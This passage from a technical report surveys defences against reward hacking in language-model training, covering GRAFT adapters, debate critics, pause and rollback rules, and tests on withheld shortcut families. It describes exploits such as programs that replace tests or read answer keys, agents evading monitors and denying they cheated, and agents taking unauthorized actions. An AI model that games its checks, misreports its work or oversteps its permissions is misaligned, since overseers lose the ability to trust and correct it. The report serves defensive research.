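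The second and third shortcuts did not appear in this experiment, even though the monitor never flagged them. The model already earned full reward by replacing the test, so it had little to gain from discovering another shortcut. This explanation depends on the monitor detecting the shortcut that training finds first. If training had found one of the other two first, both adapters would have learned it.

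The method also worked in some cases where the model kept using undetected shortcuts throughout training. Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2, a small model with 135 million parameters, in six toy environments. In one, the model answered simple questions and got extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" when the question was about colour. The monitor missed only "indeed", so penalizing the other three words produced a model that consistently said "indeed". With GRAFT, the model learned to use such words but not which ones the monitor missed, and deleting the forget adapter removed much of the habit. Across the six environments, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method tested.

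One possible reason is that the forget adapter learns a general habit from the flagged answers and already makes the unflagged ones likely, so the retain adapter has little to learn from them. Another is that updates on unflagged shortcuts strengthen features the forget adapter already has. Ward and colleagues have only limited evidence for either explanation.

GRAFT fails when what the forget adapter learns from detected shortcuts does not generalize to undetected ones. For example, a monitor that catches extra adverbs is unlikely to help against a program that recognizes its tests. The method can also remove useful skills if the forget adapter learned them, and it cannot teach the desired behaviour if the model produces only shortcuts during training. GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a reward penalty. Without separate training of the retain adapter, performance on the intended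 task fell to nearly zero in two of the toy environments.

In a larger experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained reward hacking. They labelled only 20% of the hacking sessions, yet the trained model never hacked on 99 test tasks, even when a prompt told it to. A model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on about 30% of tasks when given the same prompt. However, the researchers ran each method only once, and they chose the labelled sessions at random, whereas a real monitor would tend to miss particular kinds of shortcut.

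These experiments still justify caution with reward penalties. A monitor that does not affect the reward remains more useful for measurement, because training does not reward the policy for evading it. A developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing, as Ward and colleagues suggest.

### Training a critic together with the policy

A fixed judge becomes easier to fool as the policy improves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) help a fixed judge with a critic that improves alongside the policy. The same language model solves a mathematics problem and then, under a different prompt, criticizes the solution. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. Eight independent verdicts determine the reward. If six accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

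The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The researchers trained on the true answers only in a comparison run and otherwise used them only to measure results.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward from the true answers | 77.3% |

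The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak for many more training steps. Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. A developer without true answers doesn't know when to stop training, so a long plateau is more useful than a slightly higher peak. Debate training took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

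This method may help against unidentified shortcuts because the critic earns reward for any flaw it can demonstrate to the judge, whether or not a developer has named it. If the policy learns to write subtler errors, the critic may be able to point them out because it has the same knowledge. But the critic would probably miss an error that comes from a false belief, because it shares the policy's parameters.

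The critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also describe concurrent work, on easier mathematics problems, in which the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that trained agents in a related game settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the judge's role or conveyed no information.

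A developer can check beforehand whether a critic is likely to help. In experiments on code and logic, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that the benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge verified criticisms instead of accepting them on authority. Debate helped mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers, the kind of error that rewards shortcuts. A small set of problems with known answers is enough to compare the critic with the judge. The developer should repeat the comparison during training and count both the good answers the judge rejects and the bad ones it accepts.

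### When to pause, relabel or roll back

All these methods leave the developer to decide when training has gone wrong. Stopping training is a realistic option even for large companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies temporarily halted some reinforcement learning in 2026 after agents in testing environments took unauthorized actions on the internet.

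A developer who saves the policy regularly and audits a random sample of answers from each saved version can use the following rule:

| What the developer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| No new shortcut, and audited quality is at least as high as before | Continue |
| A warning sign, or one confirmed example of a new shortcut | Pause and audit more answers |
| A new shortcut, but quality has not fallen and good answers are still common | Relabel, refit the reward and resume from the current policy |
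| Quality has fallen, or good answers have become rare | Relabel, refit the reward and resume from an earlier policy |

One warning sign is that the policy's answers nearly always outscore good demonstrations. Another is that their average length, or some other property, moves outside the range of the training data. If the monitor's verdicts affect the reward, a sudden drop in flagged answers is also a reason to look more closely. None of these signs proves that the policy has learned a shortcut, but pausing to check does little harm compared with training on a faulty reward.

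The time between audits should depend on how quickly a shortcut can spread. If the shortcut's odds triple between audits, one that an audit narrowly missed at 5% of answers will reach 14% by the next audit. If its odds grow tenfold, it will reach 34%, so the developer should audit more often.

Small changes in audited quality may be due to chance. With 200 audits of each of two versions and about half the answers correct, the difference between them has a standard error of five percentage points. A fall of ten points is therefore good evidence that the policy has got worse. A smaller fall warrants more audits before rolling back.

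Rolling back to an earlier policy is necessary when the current one rarely produces good answers, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy produces. Suppose training samples 16 answers to each prompt. If 10% of answers are good, about 81% of these groups contain at least one good answer. If only 1% are good, about 85% contain none, so a perfectly corrected reward has nothing good to reinforce in most groups. An earlier policy would learn faster. The developer should choose a version from well before the first confirmed example of the shortcut, since the policy was probably using it occasionally before an audit found it.

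The developer should mainly relabel pairs with one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, including both ordinary and suspicious answers. The developer should also keep the bad answers from the abandoned policy, because an earlier version may write too few of them to correct the reward. Resuming training with the old reward would probably lead to the same shortcut again.

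Before resuming training, the developer should test the refitted reward on examples of the shortcut that were not used in the refit. If it still scores them above good answers, more labels of the same kind may not help, as with the reward model that could measure only length. The developer should then keep training paused until they have a more capable reward model, a stricter verifier or a judge with access to better information.

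## Testing a defence on shortcuts withheld from it

After fixing a shortcut, a developer can test the new reward on fresh examples of it, but the next shortcut may look different. Developers can't test a defence on a shortcut nobody has identified, so the closest substitute is one that the testers know about but the defenders don't.

The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where an attack is a change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested defences on attacks absent from their training, including four new ones, and found that existing defences gave little protection. The result can depend on which attack the testers withhold. *Defense-VAE* (2018) trained a defence on two of three attacks and tested it on the third, withholding each attack in turn. The defence did about as well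 against two of the withheld attacks as it did when trained on all three, but was much less accurate against the other.

### Running the test

For a reward signal, the procedure has five steps:

1. Testers collect or plant several families of shortcut. A family is a group of shortcuts that work the same way, such as programs that alter their own tests.
2. They show the defenders some families and keep the others secret.
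3. The defenders build the whole defence, including any penalties, monitors and stopping rules, and then freeze it.
4. The testers train one copy of the reference policy against the defended reward and another against the undefended reward. Both runs last at least as long as the real one will.
5. An independent check measures how often each policy uses each family and how good its answers are overall.

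Without the undefended run, testers could mistake a weak attack for a strong defence. The research group EleutherAI describes this difficulty in *Investigating reward hacking*. It planted exploits in coding problems and trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them, but the models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for them. Without that prompting, any defence would have seemed to work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites research arguing that a model's use of an exploit depends on how complex the exploit is compared with honest work, and on how well the model can search. The test should therefore use the policy that the developer intends to train, on the kinds of task planned for its training.

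An easy shortcut can hide a harder one, as in the GRAFT experiment, so the testers should also run each withheld family with the others disabled.

The check has to measure quality as well as cheating, because a policy that refuses every request never cheats. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) therefore reports both the hacking rate and the share of programming problems solved. The policy's own account of its behaviour can't replace these measurements. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and called cheating wrong less than half the time.

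Testing a defence on new tasks is also not a substitute for testing it on new families of shortcuts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalties for detected hacking during training reduced a model's hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one outside set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another. The effect carried over to unfamiliar problems, but this does not show that it would carry over to shortcuts the detector misses.

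### Why a fixed set of answer pairs is not enough

It takes much less compute to give the reward model a fixed set of answers and count how often it prefers the better one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a demanding test of this kind with 1,865 prompts, most of which have one correct answer and three incorrect ones. Its scores predicted performance in best-of-n selection well. For reinforcement learning, however, the highest-scoring reward model was not always the best choice, and results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

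Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. Accuracy counts every error equally, but an error does little harm if the overrated answer still scores below the policy's average, because training will not reinforce it. A version of accuracy that ignores such errors usually predicted the gain better, though the correlation remained below 0.4.

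One of their theorems seems to contradict the earlier example in which a worthless answer starts at one in 10,000 and takes over. It states that errors on rare answers hardly affect training. But the guarantee covers only a limited training time T, and requires the share of these answers at the start to be at most

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where ε is the allowed difference between the resulting policy and one trained on the true reward, Δ is the largest error in the score, and B is the largest length of an answer's feature vector. With Δ and B equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01, the limit is about one in 1.1 million for T = 1 and one in 24 billion for T = 2. An error that is harmless in a short run may therefore matter in a longer one.

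Accuracy on a fixed test, like accuracy on held-out comparisons, can mislead if its answers differ substantially from the policy's own, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), average scores miss errors among the highest-scoring answers, even when the answers are the policy's own. Testers should therefore audit a sample of the highest-scoring answers separately.

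### Training the attacker last

Suppose an old policy learned to pad its answers, and the defenders then added a penalty for padding. If the testers score the old policy's answers with the new reward, every answer will fail and the defence will look perfect, even though a policy trained against the new reward might learn to flatter the user instead.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, therefore calls for attacks adapted to the details of the finished defence, and says that tests without them are of very limited use. It also warns that attacks often fail because the testers applied them incorrectly. In reinforcement learning, the mistake could be a poor learning rate or too strong a KL penalty. The testers should try several settings and judge the defence by the worst result. If the defenders change anything afterwards, the testers need to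 train a new attacker.

An attacker adapted to the finished system can find many exploits that its developers missed. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the developers set an agent to search their training environments for exploits after they had developed clean-up procedures. The agent found many that they had not seen in training and that the procedures did not cover. They repeated the process until the agent found no more, though a search that finds nothing has the limits described earlier.

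### Ten families, three withheld

Suppose the testers have ten families of shortcut and show the defenders seven, withholding the other three. The undefended policy learns all ten. A family counts as blocked if the defended policy uses it in fewer than 1% of its answers.

| Families | Blocked | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the defenders | 6 of 7 | 86% | 42% to 99.6% |
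| Withheld | 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |

The estimate for a new shortcut is 67%, not the combined rate of 80%, but its interval is so wide that it is of little use. The gap between 86% and 67% is not evidence that withholding a family made it harder to block, because if the two failures had fallen at random among the ten families, the defence would have failed on at least one of the three withheld families 53% of the time.

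Blocking all three withheld families would still be weak evidence for a defence, because one that blocks only half of all families would do so one time in eight. The table shows how many withheld families are needed to support a stronger claim.

| Withheld families, all blocked | Share of families the defence blocks, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | at least 37% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 29 | at least 90% |
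| 59 | at least 95% |

Auditing more answers does not change these figures. With 10,000 audits per family, the testers would know very precisely how often the policy uses each one, but they would still have results for only three. A family that the undefended policy never learned should not count. If one of the two blocked families was never learned, the result would be one withheld family blocked out of two.

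The testers can get a withheld result for each of the ten families by rotating which ones they withhold. They divide the families into groups of three, three, two and two, withhold one group at a time, and have the defenders build a new defence for each round, four in all. The results measure how well the defenders' method works, but the final defence is built with all ten families, so it has no withheld result of its own.

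All these calculations assume that the next shortcut is drawn at random from the same pool as the tested ones. That pool contains only shortcuts the testers could think of or find, so the true success rate may be lower. The test is also too easy if the withheld families resemble the ones shown to the defenders. The auditor that Beigi and colleagues trained on padded answers also worked fairly well on flattery, so showing the defenders padding and withholding flattery would make the defence look better than it is. It is better to withhold related families together.

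### RewardHackBench, Terminal Wrench and EleutherAI's exploits

Developers can take some of their test material from published work. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of answers covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. In each pair, one answer is sound and the other has a flaw that its style may hide. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For most of these, a language model rewrote a good answer to add one flaw, such as an invented court case, while keeping its length and structure. The other pairs come from an older test. Eight reward models preferred the sound answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but each had weaknesses. One preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time when the flawed answer had dropped caveats such as "likely".

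The researchers had named all 13 patterns in advance, but part of their experiment amounts to a test on withheld patterns, because they edited each reward model using only the three or four legal patterns on which it did worst. For those patterns, they found the directions in the model's internal representation that separated flawed answers from sound ones, then removed those directions from the weights of the layer that computes the score. The averages below come from their results for the eight models.

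| Patterns | Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Used for the edit | 62.3% | 86.2% |
| Not used for the edit | 79.9% | 80.9% |

The edit removed about 63% of the errors on the patterns it targeted and 5% of the errors on the others. The paper's text gives the average gain on the targeted patterns as 21.1 points instead of 24. A defender who looked only at the targeted patterns would greatly overestimate the protection. Liu and colleagues write that all eight models improved on the other patterns, but three got worse in their own results. They did not train a policy against the edited reward models, so the results cover only the first, less demanding kind of test.

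In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for shortcuts without starting from a list of known ones. They told language models to pass the automatic checks on 1,860 command-line tasks for agents without doing the work. After more than 40,000 trials and a second, more thorough round, they confirmed that 331 of the tasks were exploitable. The dataset contains 3,632 successful exploits by three models from early 2026, which the researchers sorted into 11 categories after collecting them. The most common, in 62% of the exploits, was a program that passes the tests but contains no real logic. Other exploits replaced system programs or read the answer key.

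This is closer to the real problem, because the exploits came from the search and most are specific to one task. But they are now public, so a defender could have trained on them, and the collection leaves out anything those three models could not find. A tester withholding a category also has to remove every exploit that belongs to it, and the average exploit belongs to nearly two.

Bercovich and colleagues also measured how well a language model could detect the exploits from a record of the agent's work. When they set the detector to flag 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of the exploits if it could read the agent's written reasoning and 44% if it saw only the actions and their results. An independent check should therefore test the finished work rather than depend on what the agent writes about it.

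EleutherAI's collection has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit that its researchers planted. Each type has its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier provides the true result. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When a prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the withheld types. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

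These figures measure how hacking spreads to new exploits, not how well a defence works. They matter for the withheld-family test because a policy that learns a shown shortcut may become more likely to look for the withheld ones. The size of this effect depends on the model, so a result for Qwen may not hold for GPT-OSS. The collection suits the full procedure because it has both faulty and secure verifiers, but someone would have to add a defence and get a policy to find the exploits through reinforcement learning.

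### Cheating rates of finished agents

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a different kind of evidence, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often finished agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file another team was still using.

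| Agent | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, but small differences could be. Faisal reports, for example, a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. An average can also hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. An agent that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%.

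A low rate of cheating is good news for someone who wants to use the agent, but the reward that trained it may still contain exploits that the agent has learned, for other reasons, not to use. AISI attributes cheating largely to the details of training, including alignment training, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A new policy trained against the same reward without that alignment training could use those exploits.

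Instructions alone can also change how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that strict rules against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, with no change to the models or the rewards that had trained them. Teammates can increase cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

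Results from different tests are hard to compare for the same reason. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, cheated in 12.6% of its 475 runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-6.2 Sol's lower rate of 1.1% may reflect better training, temptations that were easier to resist, or both.

### Signs that the defence has failed

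During a withheld-family test, any of these results counts against the defence:

- The proxy reward keeps rising after the independent measure of quality has levelled off or fallen.
- A withheld family becomes more common from one saved policy to the next, even if it is still below the 1% limit.
- The shown families disappear, but the share of bad answers among the high-scoring ones stays the same. The policy has probably moved to another shortcut.
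- The monitor flags fewer answers while audits find as many errors as before.
- One of several training runs ends in reward hacking. If that happens in one run out of five, the average may look acceptable, but the developer's real run could be the bad one.
- The policy does not cheat, but it also improves much less than it would with a reliable reward. The defence is then blocking good answers as well as shortcuts.

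A growing gap between the proxy reward and a stricter verifier's score needs to be examined before it is treated as hacking. In EleutherAI's runs, much of the gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty verifiers missed. Missing those bugs is still a fault in the verifier, but a defence against deliberate exploits would not fix it.

When a withheld family gets past the defence, the defenders will want to see it so that they can repair the reward. It then becomes a shown family, and the testers need a new one for the next round. They also need a new one if the defenders learn only what the family resembles. After the image defence in *Defense-VAE* failed on the withheld attack, the researchers added training examples from another attack with a very similar pattern. The repair was sensible, but a good result on the original attack would no longer show how the defence handles an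 attack it wasn't prepared for.
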